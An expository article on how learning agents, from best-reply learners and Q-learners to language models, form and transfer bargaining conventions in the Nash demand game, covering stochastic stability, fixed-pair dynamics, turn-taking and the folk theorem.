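# How learning agents form bargaining conventions, and how those conventions spread between counterparties

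## What is a bargaining convention, and what does it mean to learn one?

A bargaining convention is a division that the members of a population expect and demand, and no one gains by departing from it alone. Two traders who would both gain from a deal still have to agree on how to divide the gain, and often each arrives with an idea of what people in their position ask for. Game theorists study how such customs arise among agents that start without them and learn only from their own dealings. The agents may be people, simple programs or, in recent work, language models.

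In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. An equilibrium here is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can profit by changing only their own action. It is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

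### The 30/50/70 game

In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a total. Each player gets their demand if the two demands fit within the total. Otherwise, each gets a disagreement payoff, which is what they have without a deal. In *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simplify the game enough to work through by hand. The total is 100 units, players can demand only 30, 50 or 70, and the disagreement payoff is zero. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first, with the equilibria in bold.

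| | Column asks 30 | Column asks 50 | Column asks 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row asks 30** | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | **30, 70** |
| **Row asks 50** | 50, 30 | **50, 50** | 0, 0 |
| **Row asks 70** | **70, 30** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the cell where Row asks for 70 and Column asks for 30, neither player can gain by changing their demand. Row already gets the highest payoff in the game, and Column would get nothing by asking for 50 or 70, because the total would exceed 100. The same is true with the roles reversed. At 50/50, a player who asks for 70 ends up with no deal, and a player who asks for 30 gives up 20 units. In each of the other six cells, at least one player would gain by changing their demand: either the players have left units unclaimed and one of them could ask for more, or they have no deal and one of them could get 30 by asking for less.

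Self-interest and clear thinking therefore narrow the nine outcomes to three but don't determine which of the three will occur. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that when a game has several Nash equilibria, the theory alone does not predict which one players will reach. The problem gets worse when players can make finer demands, because every exact division of the 100 units is then an equilibrium.

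Stastny and colleagues accept that symmetric games offer natural focal points (outcomes that stand out to everyone), and a 50/50 split may be one. But expecting players to settle on it assumes that they both find the same thing salient and know what to do about ties. It also assumes that they are in identical positions, and buyers and sellers usually aren't.

### Conventions that people rank differently

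The standard account of convention comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 book *Convention* treats conventions as arbitrary solutions to recurring coordination problems. *Convention for One* (2026) describes it as arguably still the received view in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition. A regularity in how members of a population act in a recurring situation is a convention if these conditions hold:

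1. everyone follows it;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants it to have full compliance, provided that all but one at most already comply;
5. there is some rival regularity, incompatible with the first, about which everyone would feel the same way if it were the one in force.

Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

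Driving on the right meets the conditions, because drivers care a great deal about being on the same side as each other and hardly at all about which side it is. A 70/30 split between buyers and sellers (here and below, the buyer's share comes first) fails condition 3, because buyers prefer 70/30 to 50/50 and 50/50 to 30/70, while sellers rank the three in reverse. A driver who moves abroad only has to learn which side the locals use, but a seller who moves into a market with a 70/30 custom also has a reason to prefer a different custom.

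Verbeek (2008), in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, responds to critics who say that Lewis's conventions belong to situations without conflicting interests, and argues that conventions can also emerge where interests conflict. Economists mostly use a looser definition that allows for such cases. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing", which doesn't require the parties to like the pattern equally. The definition of a bargaining convention given at the start follows Young's. It also drops the requirement of common knowledge, because an agent that only remembers its last ten deals has no common knowledge.

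The battle of the sexes is the smallest example of a convention between people whose preferences conflict. Two people want to have dinner together, but one prefers Luigi's and the other Fabio's. The payoffs here are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| | Luigi's | Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **Luigi's** | **2, 1** | 0, 0 |
| **Fabio's** | 0, 0 | **1, 2** |

Both bold cells are equilibria, but unlike the 30/50/70 game, this one has no middle option. The players can treat each other evenly by randomising, each going to their own favourite with probability 2/3. This is also an equilibrium, but they meet only 4 times in 9. Each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is worse than always giving in. They do much better if they both watch a coin toss and go to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails, which gives each an expected payoff of 3/2.

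Tossing a coin looks like the fair answer because the game is symmetric. Stastny and colleagues change the payoffs to (4, 1) for one meeting place and (2, 2) for the other, and different principles of fairness then give different answers. Maximising the total payoff favours the first place, maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours the second, and maximising the product of the two expected payoffs favours the coin toss. Each principle is reasonable, but two agents built on different ones may fail to meet.

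### Three kinds of learner

If reasoning doesn't fix the split, experience might. What "experience" means depends on the agent, and three kinds matter most.

The simplest learner remembers demands and replies to them. In the model of Axtell and colleagues, each agent recalls what its last *m* opponents asked for, and assumes that the next opponent will ask for 30, 50 or 70 in the same proportions, $p_{30}$, $p_{50}$ and $p_{70}$. Asking for 30 then earns 30 for certain, asking for 50 earns $50(p_{30}+p_{50})$ on average, and asking for 70 earns $70\,p_{30}$ on average. The agent makes the demand with the highest expected earnings, except that with a small probability it picks a demand at random. An agent that remembers two demands of 30, six of 50 and two of 70 expects to earn 30, 40 and 14 from demands of 30, 50 and 70, so it asks for 50. The design goes back to models that Peyton Young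 published in 1993. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) describes the agents in those models as playing "myopic best replies to the recent history of play". They are myopic because they consider only the next round, and a run of unusual opponents can badly mislead them.

A Q-learner doesn't model the opponent at all. It keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for each action *a* in each situation *s*, as an estimate of what that action is worth, and after every round it nudges the number toward what happened:

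$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the situation that follows, α (between 0 and 1) sets how far one round moves the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If γ is zero, the rule simply moves the old value a fraction α of the way toward the latest reward. For example, if α is 0.1 and the learner currently values a demand of 70 at 40, a successful demand raises the value to 43 and a failed one lowers it to 36. The learner usually takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally tries one at random. The designer decides what *s* contains, which might be nothing, the demands of the last round, or the name of the counterparty (the agent on the other side of the deal). Including the counterparty's name will matter a good deal.

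Nash-Q learning tries to compute an equilibrium and learn toward it, by treating the agents' current values as a payoff table and solving that table at each step. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the proof that it converges requires every such table to have either an outcome that is best for all players at once or a saddle point, roughly an equilibrium at which no player suffers if another departs. The 30/50/70 game has neither. Because it has several equilibria, the agents may each solve for a different one and their estimates can diverge, so Nash-Q learning does not settle which split to expect.

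The third kind of learner is a language model that reads about past deals in its prompt. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, using a prompt that gave the rules and the full history of earlier rounds and then asked for a choice. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it keeps what it learns from its partner only while that history is in the prompt. Models also have habits from training. In Nash demand games, Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 per cent of the total, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. A habit like this isn't yet a convention, even if all the agents share it. If two agents each ask for 41 per cent, 18 per cent goes unclaimed, and either could ask for more without losing the deal. Language models can form actual conventions, at least where nothing is at stake in the choice.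 In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups running on most of the tested models converged on a shared label.

### Who meets whom

How agents are paired affects what an agent can infer from its counterparties' past demands. In random pairing, each round draws new pairs from a population, so the demands an agent remembers are a sample of what the population generally asks for, and its own behavior hardly affects the next sample. In fixed pairing, the same two agents meet in every round, so each remembered demand is partly a response to what the agent did the round before.

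Which conventions are possible also depends on whether the agents have roles. *Convention for One* distinguishes coordination games in which players must do the same thing, as in driving, from those in which they must do different things, as in dancing, where one partner steps back as the other steps forward. A 50/50 split requires the same demand from both agents, while a 70/30 split requires different demands. In a single population of indistinguishable agents, nobody can tell who should ask for 70, and Axtell and colleagues find that 50/50 is the only norm that can sustain itself. If the population is divided into buyers and sellers, with buyers bargaining only with sellers, all three splits can become conventions.

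The disagreement payoff can rule out some equilibria. Suppose the buyer can get 40 units elsewhere if talks fail. If all sellers ask for 70, the buyer now does better to ask for 50 and let the talks fail, because 40 is more than 30. The 30/70 split is then no longer an equilibrium, but 50/50 and 70/30 still are.

### One buyer, two sellers

Transfer is the effect that learning with one counterparty has on an agent's behaviour toward another. Suppose a buyer has dealt for a long time with seller A, who always asks for 70, and the buyer has learned to ask for 30. The buyer then meets seller B, who is used to 50/50 splits and asks for 50. An experimenter can measure transfer by having a second buyer, with no history, also bargain with B and comparing the two buyers. If the experienced buyer opens at 30 and the new one opens at 50, the terms learned with A have carried over to B.

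How long the effect lasts depends on the learner. Suppose the buyer is the first kind and has a single memory of the last ten demands from any seller, all of them 70 when it meets B. Asking for 50 earns more than asking for 30 once over 60 per cent of the remembered demands are 50 or lower, so the buyer corrects itself after seven rounds with B. A Q-learner with one table for all sellers takes longer, because its demands of 30 keep earning 30 and give it no information about what else B would have accepted. If it values a demand of 50 at zero and α is 0.1, it needs nine successful trials of 50 before that value passes 30. If it chooses at random in one round out of ten, spread evenly over the three demands, those trials take about 270 rounds. A buyer of either kind that keeps a separate record for each seller avoids the problem, but it starts with no information about B, even if B is exactly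 like A.

All this assumes that B's behavior is fixed, but B may be learning too. Suppose there are no random errors and B also remembers ten demands, all of them 50s at the start. B would switch to asking for 70 after eight rounds of hearing 30, but the buyer moves up to 50 after seven, so they settle at 50/50. If B remembers only five demands, it switches after four rounds. The buyer then hears 70 again, which confirms its expectation, and stays at 30. Transfer can therefore be self-fulfilling, because the buyer teaches B to behave like A by acting as if B already does.

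In a related test, agents finish most of their learning before they meet. Self-play pairs agents that trained together, and cross-play pairs agents that trained separately. Stastny and colleagues have in mind two companies that each train a negotiating system and deploy it without consulting the other. Studies of language models use the terms slightly differently. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), self-play pairs two fresh copies of one model, and Affonso's cross-play pairs models from different providers.

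Suppose one buyer and seller have trained together and reached a 70/30 split, and another pair has reached 30/70. Both pairs look perfect in self-play because they divide all 100 units every round. If the sellers are swapped, the first buyer and second seller both ask for 70 and get nothing, while the second buyer and first seller both ask for 30 and leave 40 units unclaimed. Drivers who had learned opposite sides of the road would also crash if they were swapped, but none of them would much mind changing sides. Here, whoever gives way in the pair that both ask for 70 gets 30 units a round instead of 70.

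## How do randomly paired learners settle on one split?

The standard model of agents who rarely meet the same partner twice comes from Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*. He called the model adaptive play, and in *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining*, published the same year, he applied it to the Nash demand game. For buyers and sellers in the 30/50/70 game, one round goes like this:

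1. Chance picks one buyer and one seller from large populations.
2. The buyer looks up a few of the sellers' recent demands, and the seller looks up a few of the buyers'. Neither sees the whole record.
3. Each makes the demand that would earn the most, on average, against the demands in their sample.
4. With a small probability ε, a player ignores the sample and picks a demand at random.
5. The new pair of demands enters the record and the oldest pair drops out.

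In Axtell and colleagues' model, each agent remembers only its own past opponents, whereas players in Young's model draw on a common record, so an unusual deal can influence players who had no part in it.

### Why the population locks in

If learners make no errors, a record in which every demand is 50 never changes, because every sample contains only 50s and the best reply is 50. The same is true of a record of only 70/30 deals or only 30/70 deals.

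A population with a mixed record can still reach one of these states because each player sees only part of the record, so chance in the sampling can align their demands. Otherwise, buyers and sellers could keep adjusting to each other without settling on a split. Suppose the record covers fifteen rounds and each player samples five. The sellers in the next ten rounds might all happen to sample the five latest rounds now on the record and so make the same demand, say 70. The buyers in the first five of those ten rounds can demand anything. The buyers in the second five might all sample the first five, see that sellers demanded only 70, and ask for 30. The record now ends with five deals at 30/70. If everyone in the following ten rounds samples only those five deals, they repeat the split, and by the end the older rounds have dropped off the record.

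That chain of coincidences is very unlikely in any particular stretch of 20 rounds. But a similar chain can start from any record, so one eventually occurs, and without errors the resulting convention is permanent. Most populations reach a convention sooner, through a less orderly sequence of plays. The argument works in any "weakly acyclic" game, where some sequence of best replies leads from every outcome to a strict equilibrium (one where a player who deviates alone does strictly worse). In the 30/50/70 game, a single reply is enough. From 70/70, for example, either player can drop to 30. Khan (2021) shows that conventions also form in weakly acyclic games under a range of other rules, as long as the rules respond to the sample.

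Small early accidents decide which convention the learners adopt. Suppose a seller's sample of buyers' demands is 30, 30, 30, 50 and 70. Asking for 30 earns 30, asking for 50 earns 40 on average, and asking for 70 earns 42, so the seller asks for 70. If one of those 30s had been a 50, asking for 70 would earn only 28 on average and asking for 50 would still earn 40, so the seller would ask for 50. That demand would then enter the record, where later buyers might sample it and adjust to it. One buyer's choice in the first few rounds can therefore change many later choices.

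Simulations by Axtell and colleagues show how much the starting point matters. In one run, 100 agents without roles, each with a memory of ten demands and a 20 per cent chance of choosing at random, had nearly all come to expect demands of 50 after 80 periods. From a different starting point, the population had split after 150 periods into agents who asked for 70 and agents who asked for 30, with individuals often switching between the two groups. In this "fractious" state, so many meetings ended without a deal or with units unclaimed that the average agent received about a quarter of the total, half of what an equal split would give. Agents have no reason to demand 50, because against opponents who ask only for 30 or 70, it succeeds exactly when a demand of 70 would. The fractious state in this run lasted more than a billion periods.

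### Counting errors

With errors back in the model, no convention is permanent. A run of mistakes can fill enough samples to change people's best replies, and the population then moves to another convention. Some conventions take more mistakes to dislodge than others, and these differences determine where the population spends its time in the long run.

Suppose all buyers and sellers ask for 50, and then some sellers ask for 70 by mistake. If a share $q$ of the demands in a buyer's sample are for 70, asking for 50 earns the buyer $50(1-q)$ on average, and asking for 30 earns 30 for certain. The buyer asks for 30 once $q$ exceeds 40 per cent.

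Under the 70/30 convention, buyers ask for 70 and sellers for 30. Suppose some sellers ask for 50 by mistake. A buyer who keeps asking for 70 earns $70(1-q)$ on average, while one who asks for 50 gets it from everybody. The buyer gives in once $q$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The table gives the other ways out as well. (For 30/70, swap the roles.)

| Convention | Mistake | New best reply | Share of the sample required |
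|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | sellers ask for 70 | buyers drop to 30 | 2/5 (40%) |
| 50/50 | sellers ask for 30 | buyers rise to 70 | 5/7 (71%) |
| 70/30 | sellers ask for 50 | buyers drop to 50 | 2/7 (29%) |
| 70/30 | buyers ask for 30 | sellers rise to 70 | 3/7 (43%) |
| 70/30 | sellers ask for 70 | buyers drop to 30 | 4/7 (57%) |
| 70/30 | buyers ask for 50 | sellers rise to 50 | 3/5 (60%) |

All six shares come from one formula, which Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Positive feedback in coordination games*, state for coordination games in general. Let $L$ be what a player loses by switching when the counterparty has conformed, and $G$ what the player gains by switching when the counterparty has made the mistake. The player switches once the share of mistakes passes

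$$\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

A buyer who drops from 70 to 50 gives up $L = 20$ and keeps $G = 50$. A buyer who drops from 50 to 30 also gives up $L = 20$ but keeps only $G = 30$. The buyer with the larger share has more to save by conceding, so a smaller risk of losing the deal is enough to make that buyer concede. A lopsided split is therefore fragile because the people who benefit from it concede more readily.

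The move to 50/50 requires mistakes only at the start. Once enough sellers have asked for 50 by accident, buyers who sample those demands ask for 50 because it is a sensible reply, and sellers who sample those buyers then do the same.

Suppose each player samples ten demands. Three mistakes in a buyer's sample can upset 70/30, but upsetting 50/50 takes four (at exactly four, demands of 30 and 50 have the same expected payoff, so some buyers will switch). If each mistake has a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of three particular mistakes is one in a million, and of four, one in a hundred million. Ignoring the number of ways the mistakes can fall, 50/50 is therefore about 100 times harder to upset. The extra mistake matters more as mistakes become rarer. If their probability drops to 1 in 1,000, 50/50 becomes about 1,000 times harder to upset.

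Stochastic stability makes this idea exact. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run fraction of time the population spends in it doesn't vanish as the error rate shrinks toward zero. Finding these states requires comparing whole routes between conventions, because a convention that is hard to leave may also be hard to reach. The population can move from either unequal convention to 50/50 with mistakes in 29 per cent of a sample. Leaving 50/50 takes mistakes in 40 per cent, and moving directly between the unequal conventions takes 43 per cent. The equal split is therefore the only stochastically stable convention.

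### Young's general result

With only three possible demands, 50/50 might look like an artefact of the menu. Young's result for finer demands is that the stochastically stable convention approximates the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash had derived in 1950 by an entirely different method, from a list of properties that a reasonable division should have. If $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' payoffs and $d_1$ and $d_2$ their disagreement payoffs, the solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

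$$(x-d_1)(y-d_2).$$

In the 30/50/70 game, the product of the two sides' gains over what they could get elsewhere is 2,500 at the equal split and 2,100 at the other two. If the buyer could get 20 units elsewhere and demands could take any value, this product would be largest when the buyer got 60.

The error-counting argument also explains why a product appears. Set the disagreement payoffs to zero, and let $f(x)$ be the most the seller can get when the buyer gets $x$. If demands come in small steps of size δ, a buyer concedes one step once mistakes make up a share $\delta/x$ of the sample, which is the formula above with $L=\delta$ and $G=x-\delta$. A seller concedes one step once the share passes $[f(x)-f(x+\delta)]/f(x)$. The buyer's threshold falls as $x$ rises, and the seller's rises. Whichever is smaller determines how easily the convention breaks, so the sturdiest convention is the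 one where they are equal. As δ shrinks, that condition becomes

$$\frac{1}{x}=\frac{-f'(x)}{f(x)},$$

which is the condition for $x\,f(x)$ to be at its maximum. Nobody in the model computes a product or cares about fairness.

The result assumes that players reply to the past without looking ahead, demands come in fine steps, mistakes are rare, and (in Young's version) every mistake is equally likely. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) summarises Young's finding that each side's bargaining power depends on how much of the past its members can observe, and that two populations alike in every respect, including sample size, end up at the equal split. Better-informed players are harder to mislead with a few unusual deals. If buyers sample twenty demands and sellers sample five, it takes eight greedy mistakes by sellers to bring a buyer down from 50 but only two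 by buyers to bring a seller down.

The Nash solution remains the stochastically stable one under some changes to the model. Dawid and Dermietzel cite work with other kinds of best-reply learning, including *Equilibrium selection in bargaining models* (Binmore, Samuelson and Young, 2003) and Sáez-Martí and Weibull's model, in which some agents are more sophisticated. They also note that the Nash solution usually stops being stochastically stable if, before bargaining, the parties make investments that increase the total but can't write a contract about those investments.

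### What if some mistakes are likelier than others?

Mistakes are probably not all equally likely, though it is convenient to assume they are. A seller who asks for 30 when buyers would pay 50 loses 20 units, while a seller who asks for 70 loses the whole deal. People probably make the smaller mistake more often. The logit choice rule captures this by making the probability of a demand $j$ proportional to $e^{\beta\pi_j}$, where $\pi_j$ is what the demand would earn on average and β measures how reliably the agent picks the best one. The difficulty of leaving a convention then depends on the number of mistakes needed, multiplied by how much the person who makes each one loses.

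In the 30/50/70 game, Hwang and Rey-Bellet's formula changes the most likely way out of 50/50. Sellers who ask for 70 need to make up only 40 per cent of the sample to end the convention, but each loses 50 units, giving a weighted loss of 20 (0.40 × 50). Sellers who ask for 30 need to make up 71 per cent, but each loses only 20 units, giving a weighted loss of about 14. So under the logit rule, 50/50 is most likely to end because sellers keep asking for too little and buyers learn to ask for more. Leaving 70/30 takes a weighted loss of only about 9, so 50/50 is still the stochastically stable convention.

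Perhaps people don't stray in both directions. Someone who experiments is probably hoping to get more, and economists call such departures intentional. Hwang and Rey-Bellet compare the two cases under the logit rule. If agents can stray in either direction, the Nash solution survives. If they only ever try for more, a different division is stochastically stable, the one at which

$$\left(\frac{f(x)}{x}\right)^2=-f'(x).$$

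This division always lies between the Nash solution and equal payoffs. All three coincide in a plain split of 100 units and differ only when the two sides' opportunities differ. Suppose the most the seller can get is $100-x^2/400$ when the buyer gets $x$. The Nash solution gives the buyer about 115 and the seller 67, the new solution gives them about 103 and 74, and equal payoffs would be about 83 each. The new solution is more equal than the Nash solution because some of the drift away from equal payoffs comes from overgenerous mistakes on the losing side, like those of the sellers above, and intentional experimenters don't make them.

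The outcome also depends on what happens when the two sides' demands nearly match. In a contract game, the two sides get paid only if they name exactly the same division, so asking for too little is as bad as asking for too much. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, by Hwang, Lim and colleagues, adds logit results for this game to earlier results. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the table gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

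| How agents stray | Nash demand game | Contract game |
|---|---|---|
| all mistakes equally likely | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
| equally likely, but only upward | Nash solution | Nash solution |
| costly mistakes rarer | Nash solution | a new "logit" solution |
| costly mistakes rarer, and only upward | between Nash and equal payoffs | equal payoffs |

The bottom row probably describes people best. When Hwang and colleagues ran a contract game in the laboratory, 83 per cent of departures from the best reply were consistent with an attempt to get more, and departures were rarer when the best reply paid well. But under the logit rule the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the loss, so the selected division can change if one side's payoffs are measured on a different scale, whereas Nash's solution stays the same.

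The prediction that two similarly placed sides will eventually split 50/50 is fairly robust, at least among agents who reply to past demands. When the sides differ, the prediction depends on assumptions about how people make mistakes, which nobody derives from the rules of the game.

### How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time in the long run, but getting there can take a very long time. Axtell and colleagues started ten agents in the fractious state with an error rate of 10 per cent and measured how long they took to reach the equal split. It took more than 100,000 periods on average when agents remembered 13 demands, and about a million when they remembered 18. An agent makes about one deal per period, so at one deal a day, 100,000 periods would last more than 270 years. The wait grows exponentially with memory length and with the number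 of agents, because mistakes have to accumulate in many agents' memories at nearly the same time. In populations with visible groups and a 70/30 split between them, such transitions were so rare that Axtell and colleagues did not try to estimate the time.

Rare mistakes make the theory's prediction sharp, as in the comparison of three mistakes with four, but they also mean that a population takes a long time to reach the favoured convention. If mistakes are common enough for the population to move within a realistic time, it will also spend a good part of that time away from that convention.

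The wait can be much shorter if people deal mainly with their neighbours. A small group can switch by accident and the change can then spread outward, so the size of the whole population matters less. Axtell and colleagues note this but point out that neighbours also meet repeatedly, which makes this a different model from random pairing.

In practice, then, the convention a population reaches first usually matters more than the one it would favour after a million rounds. In *Learning Bargaining Conventions* (2018), Peter Vanderschraaf argues that agents who learn inductively, by projecting past behaviour forward, can arrive at different conventions in the same bargaining problem. Two of these conventions, equal shares of the good and equal gains in payoff, can come to look focal, and equal gains tend to prevail when the two conflict.

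### Learners that copy each other

Everything so far assumes that agents work out a best reply, but many learners don't, and may instead copy whoever is doing well. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents who met at random and occasionally copied successful strategies, with a 1 per cent chance of adopting a random strategy instead. Agents could demand any multiple of a tenth of the total. If a pair's demands added up to no more than the total, the two agents divided all of it in proportion to their demands. When each strategy was a fixed demand, nearly all agents soon demanded half, and this result held in every variation the authors tried.

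They then added a strategy they call responsive. A responsive agent recognises the other's strategy and takes whatever is left, or half if the other is also responsive. An earlier mathematical analysis by Tore Ellingsen (1997) suggested that this should help populations settle on equal splits, because in the only stable populations most agents insist on half, a minority are responsive, and all of them split equally.

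In a typical simulation run of 50,000 periods, demands stayed close to half until around period 23,000. The equal split then collapsed for nearly 10,000 periods, with frequent disagreement and low payoffs, before it returned. The collapse starts because responsive agents and agents who insist on half earn the same when they meet each other, so responsive agents can become common by chance. Then a random change produces a few agents who demand everything. Responsive agents give it to them, so the greedy strategy earns high payoffs and others copy it. Once greedy agents have replaced the responsive ones, they are left to meet each other and earn nothing.

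How far demands are from an equal split depends on whom agents can copy. When every agent updated at the same time, once every 50 periods, and copied the best of five randomly chosen agents, demands differed from half by an average of 22 per cent of the total. The average difference was about 3 per cent when they copied the best of the whole population. Copying the best of everyone makes the population uniform almost at once, so it moves quickly through bad conventions until it returns to the equal split.

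This result challenges the equal split more seriously than the logit results do, because it appears even though the two sides are identical. But it depends on agents being able to read a stranger's strategy before bargaining, which few people can do reliably.

### Reinforcement learners and the ultimatum game

*Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls, 2008), an early study with reinforcement learners, shows how much the learning rule can matter. Its agents played the ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division of 10 units and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Each agent was a learning automaton that kept a single number, which was both its offer and the least it would accept. In each game, it tested that number and a random one nearby, then moved toward whichever had earned more. If both attempts failed, proposers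 raised their number and responders lowered theirs. The program drew pairs from a network with a few highly connected agents and assigned roles at random.

Agents play both roles equally often, so any number they share gives them 5 units per game on average, and they have no reason to prefer one shared number to another. Still, populations made up only of learners ended up offering and accepting about 0.01. De Jong and colleagues attribute this to their learning rule, which makes two automata that are learning to match each other adjust downward faster than upward. The result happens to resemble the textbook prediction for selfish players, that proposers offer next to nothing and responders accept it.

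They then added agents that always offered 4.5 and refused anything less, as stand-ins for people. When these agents made up 30 per cent of a population of 200, the average across everyone was only 2.6 after 3,000 games per agent, so the learners averaged about 1.8. The learners were still mostly agreeing with each other on low offers.

The outcome changed when agents could drop a partner who offered too little and link to one of that partner's neighbours instead. The average rose to 4.45, and it took about 540 games per agent rather than 2,800. With this option, in populations of 100, only 10 per cent of the agents had to be fixed to bring the learners to about 4.5. Young's players can't switch partners, because they must bargain with whoever they are randomly paired with.

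## What changes when the same two agents keep meeting?

A buyer and a seller who deal only with each other remember only their own dealings, so each pair has to find its own split. A randomly mixing population usually settles on a single convention because its members keep sampling one another's demands. A hundred fixed pairs, by contrast, can hold all three conventions of the 30/50/70 game at once, and nothing pushes them toward a common one.

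### The first few rounds

Suppose a buyer and a seller play the 30/50/70 game with each other every round. Each remembers the other's last ten demands and makes the demand that would earn the most against them. With no history to go on, both pick their first demand at random. If they make no errors after that, the opening round determines all their later demands.

| First demands | What follows | Convention |
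|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | both repeat their demands | 50/50 |
| 70, 30 | both repeat their demands | 70/30 |
| 30, 70 | both repeat their demands | 30/70 |
| 30, 50 (or the reverse) | 50, 70; then 30, 50; then 50, 50 | 50/50 |
| 70, 50 (or the reverse) | 50, 30 twice; then 50, 50 | 50/50 |
| 30, 30 or 70, 70 | both always make the same demand, either 30 or 70 | none |

Five of the nine possible openings lead to 50/50, one leads to 70/30, and one leads to 30/70. Among a hundred pairs, about 56 would therefore divide equally and about 11 would settle on each unequal split.

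The other 22 pairs never divide the whole total, because two agents with the same rule and the same experience always make the same demand. Both open at 70, drop to 30, then go back up to 70. A single mistake can end this pattern. If the seller mistakenly asks for 30 instead of 70 in the third round, the buyer has heard 30 in two rounds out of three and keeps asking for 70. The seller has heard 70 in two rounds out of three, so it keeps asking for 30 and permanently gets the smaller share.

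Other learners are just as sensitive to small differences. In the game of chicken, each player wants to stand firm but would rather yield than have both stand firm. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that when two simple learners play it, one ends up always standing firm and the other always yielding, and small differences in their initial parameters determine which does which. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies Q-learners that keep only one value per action. For games with two actions, it proves that any pair of actions that are strict best replies to each other, after accounting for random exploration, is stable, meaning that learners whose values start close to it return to it.

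Learning about a particular partner can benefit both sides. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (2024) simulated two players who each chose demands using a model of the other. Without learning, they reached a deal in about 77 per cent of rounds on average. When they updated their models from experience, they made more deals and earned higher profits.

### Taking turns

A fixed pair can also alternate, which strangers can't easily do. If the buyer gets 70 in odd rounds and the seller gets 70 in even rounds, each averages 50. In the 30/50/70 game they could get the same average by always asking for 50, but some games have no equal option. In the battle of the sexes, a couple who alternate between Luigi's and Fabio's each average 3/2, as much as they would get by tossing a coin to choose. Some human pairs start alternating without discussing it.

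An agent needs some memory to alternate, because it has to track whose turn it is. A Q-learner with one value per demand can't represent a rule like "ask for 70 if I got 30 last time". Remembering the last payoff may be enough, since an agent that just received 70 can ask for 30 next, and one that just received 30 can ask for 70. Remembering both demands is safer, because a payoff of 30 could also mean that both agents asked for 30.

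Starting to take turns is harder, because if both agents ask for 70 and get nothing, they have the same information, and if they follow the same rule they will clash again. *How individuals learn to take turns* simulated agents that remembered the last round and changed their response when it had been giving below-average payoffs. These agents learned to alternate, but they needed a little randomness to discover the pattern and to synchronize.

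Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019), in *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, tested Q-learners that knew only their last outcome. Two agents each chose between a high and a low reward, and both got nothing if they chose the same one. In preliminary results, the agents could always reach turn-taking if the discount factor γ was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and they played more than 100,000 rounds. People need about 25 rounds. When the program reduced an agent's reward for having recently earned less than its partner, turn-taking became common within 10,000 rounds, even at γ = 0.9.

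Equal payoffs don't prove that agents are taking turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had two to ten Q-learners compete for a prize that paid in full only if a single agent claimed it. The learners' total rewards often looked nearly equal, but the learners alternated less regularly than agents that moved at random. This happened even when they could see who had won the last round, so memory makes turn-taking possible but doesn't guarantee it. The two-agent runs, however, lasted only 1,000 rounds, less than a hundredth of what Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's unmodified learners needed.

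Language models can pick up the pattern faster because they read the history directly. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 correctly predicted an alternating partner's choices from the fifth round of a battle of the sexes, and from the third when the prompt presented GPT-4 as an observer. To take turns, though, the model also has to act on its prediction.

### Threats and the folk theorem

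Alternating between 70/30 and 30/70 requires no threats, because both splits are equilibria of a single round. Repetition can also sustain outcomes that are not single-round equilibria, if each agent expects that taking more now will leave it with less later.

According to the folk theorem, two players can sustain any average payoffs the game can produce if they expect to keep meeting indefinitely and care enough about the future. Each player must still get more than it could secure against a partner determined to hurt it.

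In the 30/50/70 game, an agent can always secure 30, so a pair could sustain average payoffs of 62 and 38, or a wasteful 40 and 40. To get 40 each, one agent asks for 50 and the other for 30, and they swap every round, leaving 20 units unclaimed each time. Either agent could take the extra 20 in any round, but its partner would then ask for 70 in every later round. The threat is credible because the resulting 70/30 split is an equilibrium, so the partner would have no reason to lower its demand. Both agents do better to keep alternating when γ, the weight they give to future rewards, is above about 0.71.

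The theorem gives the range of possible conventions but doesn't predict which one a pair will reach. More sophisticated learning doesn't necessarily narrow the range. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) recounts a proof that the play of rational learners eventually resembles an equilibrium of the repeated game, but there are usually very many of these equilibria. Rational learners who almost ignore the future converge to equilibria of the single-round game.

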